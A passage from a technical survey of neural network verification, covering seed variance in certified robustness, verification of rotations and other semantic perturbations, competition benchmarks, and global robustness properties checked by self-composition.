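Training starts from random choices fixed by a number called the *seed*, so each seed gives a slightly different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained the same four-layer MNIST network with ten seeds, stopping each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per query.

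The ten networks were almost identical in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified robustness was not:

| ε | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

On a second task, detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

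The idea of a critical ε helps explain the MNIST figures. The mean falls by about 30 points each time the radius grows by 0.001, so most images must have critical values close together in this range. A seed that moves them all by 0.001 will then change the share proved robust by about 30 points. Le and Cao tested radii at which certification falls from high to low, where such shifts have the largest effect. At a single radius in that range, one network can therefore look far more robust than another that tolerates almost as much change.

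Le and Cao compare this spread with the largest gains reported in 11 papers on robust training, which were between 2 and 9.85 points. None of the papers gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that such gains are unconvincing. A difference in training weakens the comparison. Their own networks had ordinary training, whereas the 11 papers trained networks specifically for certification, often at much larger radii, and nobody has shown that seeds matter as much in that setting. The missing confidence intervals are still a fair complaint, because a gain from a single training run could be due to luck.

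They also checked whether seeds that did well on the first 50 images did well on the other 50. On MNIST the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.966, so some of the networks really were more robust than others. On the Mars images it fell as low as 0.31, so picking the best seed on one set of images would not reliably give the best network on another.

Even for a fixed network, 100 images give a coarse estimate. If the true share is near 50%, the standard error from the choice of images is 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. Comparisons are somewhat more precise when two networks are tested on the same images, but a difference of two or three points on 100 images still means very little.

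### How far the defence reaches

Researchers who know these objections still have good reasons to use the property, one of which is that it is precise and available. Albarghouthi argues that even without a full definition of the task, we can often state some properties that a network should have. A norm ball turns each labelled image into a claim about infinitely many unlabelled ones, without anyone having to look at them. Gilmer and colleagues call this *label propagation*, and observe that the rest of the input space is hard to evaluate automatically. The argument is sound as long as every image in the ball should have the same label as the one at its centre. On MNIST, this condition fails for many images at ε = 0.4 and for a fair number at 0.3.

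A network that fails the property at a small radius also has a real defect. Gilmer and colleagues strongly criticize the norm ball, but they write that errors found by such attacks "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible". The experiment by Afzal and colleagues supports this, since nearly all of the refuted cases contained a clear mistake. A counterexample at ε = 0.03 is therefore informative even to someone who doubts that the ball itself matters.

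A proof of robustness has a more limited value, especially for security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make an altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found none. A spammer can write a message from scratch, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Robust training may also reduce ordinary accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three classifiers in which the most useful robust one was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure holds for one dataset, one kind of attack and the training methods of 2018, but anyone who trades accuracy for certified robustness has to make a similar estimate.

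According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the norm-ball test in its usual form intended it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best methods trained networks directly for the chosen norm and radius, and they did not seem to help against other kinds of change.

A different defence concerns the verifiers, not the classifiers. It rests on the argument by König and colleagues that most other verification tasks can be translated into local robustness queries. The robot arm from 2010 shows how a translation can work. Its network should predict a position y between −0.35 and 0.35 metres for all joint angles. We can shift and rescale each angle so that it runs from −1 to 1, which makes the set of all possible inputs a ball of radius 1 around the middle position. We can then add a layer that computes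 two scores:

> inside = 0.35 − relu(y) − relu(−y), outside = 0.

The two ReLU terms add up to the absolute value of y, so y stays within the limits exactly when the network assigns the label "inside" at every point in the ball. Any verifier that supports local robustness and the network's own activation functions can therefore accept the query.

This translation shows that a tool built for norm balls can express a wider range of properties, but not that it will be good at proving them. The translated ball fills the input space of a network with six inputs, while the ball around an MNIST image is a tiny region in 784 dimensions where many neurons stay fixed in one state. A method that is fast on one may well be slow on the other, so choosing a verifier requires a benchmark that contains both kinds of query.

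## Perturbations with a physical or linguistic meaning

A slight rotation or a one-pixel shift can move an image outside any useful norm ball, so a proof about such a change needs its own specification. Researchers call these changes *semantic perturbations* because each has a physical or linguistic meaning, such as turning the camera or rewording a sentence. *OccRob* (2023), which verifies networks when something covers part of the image, reports only a few studies of semantic perturbations and many of other kinds.

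Most verifiers take a box of inputs, but the images that a rotation can produce do not form a box. Researchers therefore write the change as a formula with a few parameters, such as an angle, or train a generative network to produce the changed images. For text, they convert sentences into vectors and enclose the vectors of the reworded versions in a box.

The set of inputs given to the verifier may differ from the intended set. If it contains extra inputs, a proof still covers all the intended ones, but a counterexample may be one of the extras. If it leaves out some intended inputs, a proof does not cover those. The same set can have both faults.

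### Brightness and other exact formulas

Brightness and contrast are the easiest case. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, add the change to the network as extra layers. If a pixel has the value x, a contrast change c and a brightness change b turn it into

> relu(z) − relu(z − 1), where z = (1 + c)x + b.

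The two ReLUs keep the result between 0 and 1. For a given image, x is a known number, so z is linear in b and c. These layers and the classifier together form a network with only two inputs, b and c. A verifier can check a box of values for these inputs, and the box describes exactly the images with the chosen changes in brightness and contrast.

A researcher could instead use a norm ball large enough to contain the brightened images, along with all noise of the same strength. Mohapatra and colleagues ran the same verifiers with the norm ball and with the extra layers. The largest change they could prove harmless was about 100 to 1,000 times larger with the extra layers. Splitting the range of the parameters into smaller pieces increased it by a further 100 to 300%. Splitting works well here because there are only one or two parameters.

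Some semantic perturbations can be checked without a verifier. Shifting an image by up to two whole pixels in each direction gives 25 images, and the network can be run on all of them. Rotation angles vary continuously, so they cannot all be tested this way. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that correct answers at 30° and 30.00009° do not guarantee correct answers at the angles in between.

### Enclosing a rotated image

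Rotation is harder because the rotated pixels no longer line up with the grid. To fill each pixel of the rotated image, software finds the corresponding point in the original and takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. This method, called bilinear interpolation, makes the pixel's value a nonlinear function of the angle. A verifier could bound each step separately, but it would lose some precision every time.

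In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, bounded the whole calculation at once. Their tool, DeepG, encloses each pixel between two straight lines that depend on the angle. In their example, a handwritten digit turns by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45°), and DeepG finds the lower line for one pixel in three steps:

1. It computes the pixel's value at five random angles. The values are 0.98 at φ = 0.1, 0.97 at 0.2, 0.92 at 0.4, 0.79 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.7. The best-fitting line that stays at or below all five is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
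2. The line may still rise above the true value between the samples. From a limit on how fast the value can change, DeepG calculates that it does so by at most 0.08, give or take a tolerance of 0.02.
3. It lowers the line by 0.10, which gives 0.97 − 0.90φ. This bound holds at every angle in the range.

A box would need a single lower limit for all the angles, which could be no higher than 0.44, while the line gives a lower limit of 0.88 at φ = 0.1. The lines also tie all the pixels to the same angle, whereas a box lets each pixel vary as if the image had turned by a different angle.

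Balunović and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound on 100 random test images per dataset, leaving out those the network misclassified. They gave both methods about the same running time. They also tested 100 random versions of each image to look for errors.

| Change | Random search found an error | Proved with boxes | Proved with lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
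| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, scaling and contrast up to 5%, rotation up to 5°, slight brightness change | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |

With lines, the share of images with neither an error nor a proof is 1.4% for the CIFAR-10 rotations but 66% for the combined changes on MNIST.

These experiments also tested whether training against noise in a norm ball helps with shifts. Random shifts of up to two pixels caused errors on 52% of images for an ordinary MNIST network and 45.5% for a noise-trained one. Training on shifted images reduced the rate to 4%. Noise training still helped with the proofs. DeepG proved robustness for 46.5% of images on the network trained on shifted images and 77% on one trained on both shifts and noise. Balunović and colleagues explain that the looseness of the bounds acts like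 noise on the network.

### Faster bounds and finer pieces

DeepG was slow because it solved a separate optimisation problem for every pixel. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) proved that the best line always touches at least one of the sampled points. Their tool, Super-DeepG, can therefore calculate the best line through each point directly and handle all the pixels in parallel. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.4 seconds. Part of this speedup came from running Super-DeepG on a graphics processor, which DeepG does not support.

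The speed makes it practical to split the range of angles into smaller pieces and prove each one separately. With pieces of 6°, both tools proved 86 of the 98 correctly classified MNIST images robust, the same 87.8% that Balunović and colleagues had reported. With pieces of 1°, both proved all 98 robust, so the earlier proofs had failed on the other 12 images only because the bounds were too loose.

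Training can also compensate for loose bounds. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a verifier fast enough to use during training. Cohen and colleagues found that on a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, the verifier proved about 63% of images for rotations of up to 10°, the same as Super-DeepG. On a network without such training, it proved at most 23%, however small the pieces, while Super-DeepG reached 65%. The share of images certified for rotation thus depends on the match between the verifier and the training as well as on the network's actual robustness.

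Larger images are still difficult to verify. On a TinyImageNet network from the 2024 competition, Super-DeepG verified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, ultimately want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. So far they have tested only classifiers, and they name object detection as the next step.

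In all these tools, the linear bounds enclose every image that the rotation formula can produce, plus some that it cannot. A proof therefore covers the whole range of angles, but only for rotations made by this formula. It may not cover a picture taken by a tilted camera, which has new scenery in the corners and different sensor noise.

### Camera movement as a box of pixels

The 2026 competition included four benchmarks that used semantic perturbations. The table shows the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, from the competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

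| Benchmark | What varies | Numbers that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | pixels, within limits set by camera movement | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Distribution shift | the code for a learned slant of a digit | 8 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| cGAN | a distance and four noise values | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| safeNLP | the numbers representing a sentence | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

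MetaRoom concerns robots that recognise objects indoors. Its images come from a dense *point cloud*, a set of coloured points that records a room in three dimensions. A program can use the point cloud to compute the view from any camera position. Each view is 56 pixels wide and 32 high, and the network assigns it to one of 20 classes. In each instance, the camera either moves along one axis or turns about another.

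The movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees, in either direction. At these sizes, it would take 500 adjoining instances to cover one centimetre and 2,000 to cover a turn of one degree. Between one picture and the next, a robot's camera surely moves further than one instance covers.

Only one number changes in MetaRoom, the position or angle of the camera. But the benchmark gives the verifier only the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the movement, so all 5,376 values can vary independently. This kind of box did badly for rotations in the experiments by Balunović and colleagues. MetaRoom's proposers had studied the one-parameter version in earlier research and simplified it for the competition. The loss of precision is probably one reason the movements are so small, although the competition report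 does not explain the choice.

If the pixel limits are correct, the box contains every view along the movement, so the 93 proofs apply to all of them. The six counterexamples are weaker evidence because they may combine pixel values that never occur together from any one position. Finding out whether the camera movement can cause an error would require computing views along the path and running the network on them.

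Whether the limits are correct depends on how the proposers computed them. In a picture made from a point cloud, each pixel takes the colour of the nearest point that falls on it, so the colour can change abruptly when another point comes in front. Limits computed from a sample of positions could miss such a change. The guarantee also depends on the point cloud, which records one room under one kind of lighting.

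### A generator in front of the classifier

Many of the changes that matter in practice, such as fog or wear on a road sign, have no simple formula. Researchers can instead train a *generative model*, a network that produces images from a short list of numbers called a *latent code*. They connect its output to the classifier's input and verify the two as one network for all latent codes in a small region.

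The team behind the Marabou verifier proposed the competition's distribution-shift benchmark on this principle. The generator takes an MNIST digit and a latent code and returns an altered digit, which goes to the classifier. The joined network has 792 inputs, of which 784 hold the digit and stay fixed, and eight hold the code. Another network calculates the average change for that digit, and the specification covers a ball of codes around this average. The classifier must correctly label every image the generator produces from the ball.

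In this benchmark the learned change is a *shear*, which slants the digit sideways. A shear has an exact formula, and Cohen and colleagues used it to prove that all 100 of their MNIST test images keep their labels under small shears. The benchmark is best seen as a test of the generator method on a change that is easy to check.

The ball represents only slanted digits if the generator works correctly for every code in it, and it represents all the slants of interest only if the generator learned to produce them. A verifier checks neither condition. It treats the generator as part of the network under test, so the proof applies to the images the generator produces. For a shear, a researcher could measure how much these images differ from exactly slanted ones. For fog, a researcher could compare them only with photographs, and a finite collection of photographs cannot show that the generator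 covers every case.

Counterexamples are easier to interpret than in MetaRoom because a bad latent code gives a picture, and a person can judge whether the digit is still legible and plausibly slanted. The small number of free inputs also helps the verifiers. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that α,β-CROWN was the only tool to settle all 72 instances that year. Six tools did so in 2026.

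A generator also lets a specification describe a controller's physical situation. In the LinearizeNN benchmark of the 2026 competition, one network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. A generator turns these four numbers into an image for the controller. An engineer can then specify a property for every position within two metres of the centre line, for example, which would be very hard to express in pixels. The usefulness of the result depends on how accurately the generated images depict the taxiway.

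### Two networks that check each other

The cGAN benchmark verifies the generator itself. A *conditional generative adversarial network* consists of a generator, which produces images that meet a given condition, and a discriminator, which evaluates them. Here the generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces an image, as seen from a car, of another vehicle at that distance ahead. The discriminator outputs a realism score and an estimate of the distance. The property restricts the five inputs to small ranges and requires the estimated distance to stay within a slightly wider range around the requested one.

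All the inputs are meaningful in a narrow sense, since any distance and noise values in the ranges are a legitimate request. The output condition is the problem because it contains no true distance, as nobody measures how far away the drawn vehicle looks. If the generator draws every vehicle too close and the discriminator makes the opposite error, the property still holds. If the property fails, either network may be at fault. A proof establishes that the two networks are consistent with each other, but they could easily share a mistake because they were trained on the same data.

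The condition also does not constrain the discriminator's other output, so an image that the discriminator rates as an obvious fake still passes if the estimated distance is right. The image need not show a recognisable vehicle.

α,β-CROWN refuted 12 of the 20 instances it settled, so even this agreement often breaks down. The benchmark is still informative about verifiers. Its networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some use the transformer architecture, but there are only five inputs to split. This combination is quite different from that of an image classifier with thousands of free pixels.

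### Boxes around reworded sentences

Text has no equivalent of a small change in brightness, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Researchers therefore represent a sentence as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes and a verifier can handle. Sentences with similar meanings should have embeddings close together.

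Casadio, Komendantskaya and their co-workers built the safeNLP benchmark from two collections of sentences. In one, people ask a chatbot whether it is human, a question it should answer honestly, and the other concerns medical queries to which a chatbot could give harmful advice. The benchmark takes shape in four steps:

1. For each sentence of the class to be recognised, the researchers produced variants meant to keep its meaning. They changed characters and words, and used the language model Vicuna to rewrite whole sentences.
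2. A second model, Sentence-BERT, computed the embeddings, which have 30 dimensions in the benchmark.
3. The researchers drew the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants of one sentence.
4. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the correct class everywhere in that box.

The verified network is a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs. It does not include the language models that produced the variants and the embeddings. Casadio and co-workers suggest that such a classifier could screen inputs to a larger system, so its small size may be realistic.

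The boxes contain much more than the variants. Suppose two versions of a sentence had the two-dimensional embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them would also contain (0, 1) and (1, 0), which may represent a different meaning or no sentence at all. In 30 dimensions a box has 2³⁰ corners, about a billion, and a single unusual variant can widen it in many dimensions at once.

A box may also exclude the embedding of a rewording that nobody generated, and the proof then does not apply to that rewording. Researchers in text verification call this mismatch between the region they verify and the sentences it should represent the *embedding gap*.

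α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 instances (61%), although the researchers had trained the classifiers specifically to resist attacks within such boxes. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and Sentence-BERT has no built-in way of turning it back into a sentence. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 refutations do not show that the classifiers would misclassify 662 real questions.

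For the other 418 instances, the classifier handles every listed variant correctly. Running the classifier on each variant would have shown this with much less computation, since the list is finite. The proof also covers unlisted sentences whose embeddings fall inside the box, and its practical value depends on how many of those there are. One could estimate this by having people write new rewordings and counting how many have embeddings inside the box. The same test with sentences of a different meaning would show whether the box contains inputs that the classifier should reject.

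## Properties over the whole input space or across several inputs

Most of the specifications described so far start from one example, such as an image, a camera position or a sentence. Other properties are *global*, meaning they apply to all the inputs a network can receive. For example, a bank may want its loan model to give the same answer whatever the applicant's gender, for every possible applicant.

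A test image comes with a label, so one run of the network can expose an error. A global property has no labelled reference and has to compare the outputs for two or more inputs, so a counterexample is a pair or a larger group. Properties that relate several runs of the same program are called *hyperproperties*. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, express several of them in a common form. In the four below, x and x′ are any two inputs from the box of all allowed inputs:

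- *Global robustness*: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then x and x′ get the same label.
- *Monotonicity*: if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for one chosen input i and all the other inputs are equal, then N(x′)ⱼ ≥ N(x)ⱼ (or ≤, for an output that should fall).
- *Lipschitz continuity*: max over j of |N(x′)ⱼ − N(x)ⱼ| ≤ K · max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, for a fixed number K.
- *Dependency fairness*: if x and x′ differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender, they get the same label.

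Boetius and Leue's monotonicity formula, as printed, omits the condition that the input variables other than xᵢ are equal. Without this condition, any two inputs with the same value of xᵢ would need the same output, so the output could depend only on xᵢ.

Boetius and Leue themselves call dependency fairness overly simplistic. A developer can satisfy it by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network, although the remaining inputs may reveal much of the same information.

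### Why the plain version fails, and the repairs

No useful classifier is globally robust in the sense above. If we move in a straight line from an input labelled 3 to one labelled 5, the label changes somewhere on the way, and two points on either side of the change can be as close together as we like. Only a network that gives every input the same label satisfies the property. A useful classifier can satisfy dependency fairness by ignoring the sensitive attribute, but if the other inputs may also differ slightly, the same argument rules this out.

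Katz and colleagues avoided the problem in 2017 by limiting the change in the scores instead of the label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) that such a limit does not determine whether the classification can change. They instead exempt inputs near a decision boundary. The *margin* of an input is the score of its label minus the highest other score, and the label must stay the same under the perturbation only if the margin is at least a threshold δ.

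A variant of the small network from the first section shows the effect:

> y = 0.5 − relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₂ − x₁).

The output is y = 0.5 − |x₁ − x₂|. The label is A when y is positive and B when it is negative, and the margin is |y|. If each input can move by up to ε = 0.1, x₁ − x₂ can change by up to 0.2, and so can y. Every point with a margin above 0.2 therefore keeps its label. The point (0.65, 0.34) has a margin of 0.19, and moving it to (0.75, 0.24) changes its label from A to B. The guarantee covers 60% of the unit square.

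The threshold means little unless the scale of the scores is fixed. Dividing both scores by 100 would leave every label unchanged but reduce the largest margin to 0.005. The network would then meet the property at a threshold of 0.2 because no input's margin would reach the threshold.

The *softmax* function puts the scores on a common scale by turning them into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these is the network's *confidence*. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) require the label to stay the same whenever the confidence at x exceeds a threshold. Rescaling the scores still changes the confidence, so softmax does not entirely remove the problem. With only two labels, the confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 restores the plain property except at exact ties. A network that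 passes with a threshold at or just above 0.5 may therefore be giving almost everyone the same answer.

Two years later, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) argued in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that this definition is often too strict. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. If the system using the network rejects every answer below 80%, the error does no harm. Their *symmetric* version therefore forbids a change of label only when the network is confident about both inputs. This version is appropriate only if the system discards or reviews unconfident answers.

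Another fix is to add a label meaning "not robust here". Boetius and Leue formalise this version too, and note that it lets a network give meaningless noise this label instead of a class. The network is useful only if it assigns the label sparingly.

### Joining two copies into one network

To put a property over pairs into the form that verifiers accept, researchers use *self-composition*, which means running copies of the same network side by side. Boetius and Leue build the joined network in four steps, shown here for the version of global robustness that limits the change in the scores to δ:

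1. The free inputs are the n values of x and n shifts t, each between −ε and ε. Together they form a box with 2n dimensions.
2. A small *generator* network turns them into the pair x and x′ = x + t, and clips x′ to the allowed range.
3. Two copies of N, with identical weights, process x and x′ and return y and y′.
4. A small *checker* network computes δ − max over j of |yⱼ − y′ⱼ|.

The original property holds exactly when the checker's output is at least zero everywhere in the box, so a verifier can check it with an ordinary query about one larger network. The generator and the checker compute exact formulas and need no training. Standard parts such as ReLU are enough to build them, since max(a, b) = relu(a − b) + b and |a| = max(a, −a).

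Other properties need only a different generator or checker. In the checker, "or" becomes a maximum and "and" a minimum. The margin version for a label c says that the margin of x is below δ or that x′ still has the label c, so its checker computes

> max(δ − margin of x, margin of x′),

where both margins are for label c, and the result must be above zero. For dependency fairness, the generator copies one applicant once for each value of the sensitive attribute, so an attribute with five values needs five copies of the network. For Lipschitz continuity, the checker also needs the inputs x and x′, which bypass the copies of N. The verifier must therefore support networks with branches, as α,β-CROWN does. Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, so their construction shows that existing tools can express these queries but not how many they can solve.

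Athavale and colleagues (2024) tested self-composition with the Marabou verifier on networks of up to 50 neurons. Marabou could not handle softmax, so they replaced it with a piecewise-linear approximation. The approximation is close for two labels, but with ten labels its error can reach about 0.5. Most robustness queries took less than a minute. For a network that rated the credit risk of loan applicants, Marabou found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75.

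They also checked fairness. The credit network passed for gender and for age in about 11 seconds each. A network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, had passed the robustness test above 0.5, but at every threshold they tried, changing a person's gender could change its answer. For ethnicity, the verifier found a counterexample at 99% confidence in 26 seconds and needed 171 minutes to prove the property at 99.9%. That proof applies only to people for whom the network is almost certain, and there may be very few of them.

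### What the second copy costs

Doubling the number of ReLUs squares the number of possible combinations of their states, so two copies of a 300-ReLU aircraft network have up to about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ combinations.

Simple bounds also lose the connection between the copies. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU output lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that bounds the two copies separately can only conclude that the difference between their outputs is between −1 and 1, even when both copies receive the same input and the true difference is zero. Tracking the difference directly gives a much tighter bound. A ReLU never enlarges the gap between two values, so if the neuron's inputs differ by at most 0.1 across the copies, its outputs do too.

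The tool by Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, TwoSafe, builds this connection into the description of the inputs. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes the pair as

> x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term a moves both inputs together, while b and c move them apart by at most 0.1. When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the range of a, b or c. Cutting the range of x and x′ in half would be unsound, because it would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

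*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies branch and bound to the differences. Its tool, SABRE, splits a problem into the case where a neuron's input is larger in the first copy and the case where it is larger in the second. On the aircraft networks, this solved 67 problems that bounds alone had left open, while splitting individual ReLUs solved at most 12. On CIFAR-10, SABRE's splits solved 23 and individual ReLU splits solved up to 31. The individual splits did better there at the smallest ε and worse at the largest.

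### Finding the smallest safe margin

VHAGaR, a verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, searches for the smallest threshold at which the property holds, a harder problem than checking robustness at a given threshold. It encodes two copies of the network as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Here, those variables represent the states of the ReLUs. The solver then searches for the largest margin at which a permitted change can still alter an input's label, so every input with a larger margin is safe.

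Two additions make the search faster. The first uses relations between the two copies. For example, if the change blackens a square of the image, every pixel inside the square gets darker or stays the same, and the other pixels do not change. A first-layer neuron that sees only unchanged pixels has the same value in both copies, and the value of one with only positive weights on the square cannot increase. VHAGaR propagates these relations through the layers and rules out combinations of ReLU states that violate them.

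The second addition is an attack on thousands of inputs at once that searches for vulnerable inputs with large margins and gives the solver a good starting point. Together, the two additions made VHAGaR about 79 times faster in the researchers' tests. The solver can stop at any time and return lower and upper bounds on the threshold.

The experiments used six networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons and a limit of three hours for each pair of an original and a target label. The table shows averages over these pairs. Both the thresholds and the largest margin in the dataset are given as percentages of the largest margin that any possible input can reach.

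| Network | Neurons | Permitted change | Threshold | Largest margin in dataset | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | noise, ε = 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 3.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | noise, ε = 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | noise, ε = 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | brighter by up to 0.25 | 21–23% | 42% | 65 |
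| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | shift of 1 to 3 pixels on both axes | 99% | 42% | 3.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | noise, ε = 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% | 178 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664 | black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 15–18% | 43% | 26 |

For noise on the largest network, the guarantee begins at 25% of the largest possible margin, and some real digits have margins above that. For shifts it begins at 99%, far above the margin of any image in the dataset, so the proof covers none of its digits. Larger networks did not always take longer. The one with 2,077 neurons took less than five minutes on noise, while the one with 550 used the full three hours without closing the gap.

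The thresholds are high partly because VHAGaR considers every possible image, including static that no camera would produce. A large margin on such an image can raise the threshold for all the digits. A global property avoids the need to choose test images, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that restricting it to meaningful images would require a formal description of them.

Sampling does not replace the proof. In a search of 70,000 dataset images, the highest confidence at which noise could still change the largest network's classification was 12%, about half the true threshold. The sample showed fairly well which digits were vulnerable, but it missed vulnerable inputs outside the dataset that the network classified more confidently.

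### The largest networks so far

VHAGaR's 2,077-neuron network is the largest of these for which a verifier has proved such a property over the whole input space. Among earlier verifiers of global robustness, only those for the confidence-based definition of Athavale, Teuber and colleagues were limited to tens of neurons, although Athavale, Teuber and colleagues state this limit for earlier verifiers in general.

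TwoSafe's largest proof is for a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor values. With ε = 0.001, TwoSafe proved the stricter, one-sided property over the entire input box in less than three seconds at every confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.99. With ε = 0.01, it proved the symmetric version for confidence above 0.9 and found a counterexample at 0.6, each in about 11 seconds.

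Two features of the experiment help explain these times. Training had pushed many weights towards zero, which makes verification easier. The inputs run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.001 is 0.05% of the range, a hundredth of the relative change in the MNIST experiments.

TwoSafe's proofs on an aircraft network with 300 ReLUs took between 146 and 6,914 seconds, even though the specification restricted three of the five inputs to narrow ranges. TwoSafe could not prove the stricter property within two hours at the lowest threshold, 0.6.

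SABRE's networks are larger, with up to 9,518 neurons, but its image problems, though called global, require both inputs to lie in a small ball around one image. The ball's radius is between 2/256 and 12/256 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These problems compare all pairs within the ball, unlike ordinary local robustness, but leave the rest of the input space unchecked. Including problems that bounds alone could settle, SABRE solved 319 of 817, with 50 of 156 solved on the largest network.

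These figures are hard to compare because each group chose its own definition, input region and ε. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues note that no standard benchmark for global robustness exists.

Another method avoids the search over ReLU states by limiting how much a network's scores can change. If they change by at most K times the change in the input, a large enough gap between the top score and the others guarantees that the label stays the same within a given distance of the input. A program can bound K by limiting how much each layer can enlarge a change and multiplying these limits together. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents such a program with a machine-checked proof that it is correct. The program uses the l₂ norm and handles fully connected ReLU networks without biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted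 sums). The complexity of the proof does not grow with the network.

This method gives looser bounds. In the two-input example, each layer can double a change, so the method gives K = 4, although the true value is 2. It would therefore require a margin of 0.4 when 0.2 is enough. The error can multiply from layer to layer, so the method works best on networks trained to keep the bound small.

### Regions defined by the network's own neurons

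Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, look for regions larger than a norm ball but more relevant than the whole input space. They define each region by a *neural activation pattern*, which lists some neurons that must be active (their ReLU outputs a positive value) and others that must be inactive. An input follows the pattern if it puts every listed neuron in the required state, regardless of the other neurons' states.

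Each digit's pattern is based on how often each neuron is active on the training images of that digit. With a cut-off of 99%, neurons active on at least 99% of the images go on the first list, and those active on at most 1% go on the second. The verifier then has to prove that the network labels every possible input that follows a digit's pattern as that digit. The pattern also makes the proof easier because it fixes each listed ReLU in one state, so the verifier does not have to split it.

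Marabou proved the property for the digit 1 on an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons. In the test set, 959 of the 1,135 images of a 1 (84%) follow the pattern. Balls around the training images cover 0% of these test images, because different images lie too far apart. The 84% applies only to the digit 1, although it is sometimes quoted for MNIST as a whole. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow their digit's pattern.

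At a cut-off of 100%, the list contains only neurons that behave identically on every training image of a 1. The pattern then covers 99% of the test images, but the region is so large that the verifier finds counterexamples in it. At a cut-off of 90%, the pattern covers only 11% of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the shortest pattern that still allows a proof, since fewer listed neurons mean a larger region. Verifying the patterns it estimates for large models remains impractical.

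The main objection is that the specification depends partly on the network being verified. Checking whether an image follows the pattern requires running the network, which already gives the label. The proof establishes that certain internal states always lead to the output 1, but not that the image shows a 1. If the network has learned to treat some sevens as ones, those sevens may follow the pattern, and the proof then guarantees the wrong answer. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that follows their verified pattern for 1, although they regard the label as doubtful.

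The same problem affects Geng and colleagues' combination of patterns with norm balls. They took seven MNIST images for which a verifier had found counterexamples and required the correct label only for inputs in the ball that also followed the digit's pattern. With the 99% cut-off, they proved this specification for all seven images at ε = 0.05 and for six at ε = 0.3. The network was no more robust than before, since the original counterexamples were still in the ball. The new specification excluded them because they did not follow the pattern.

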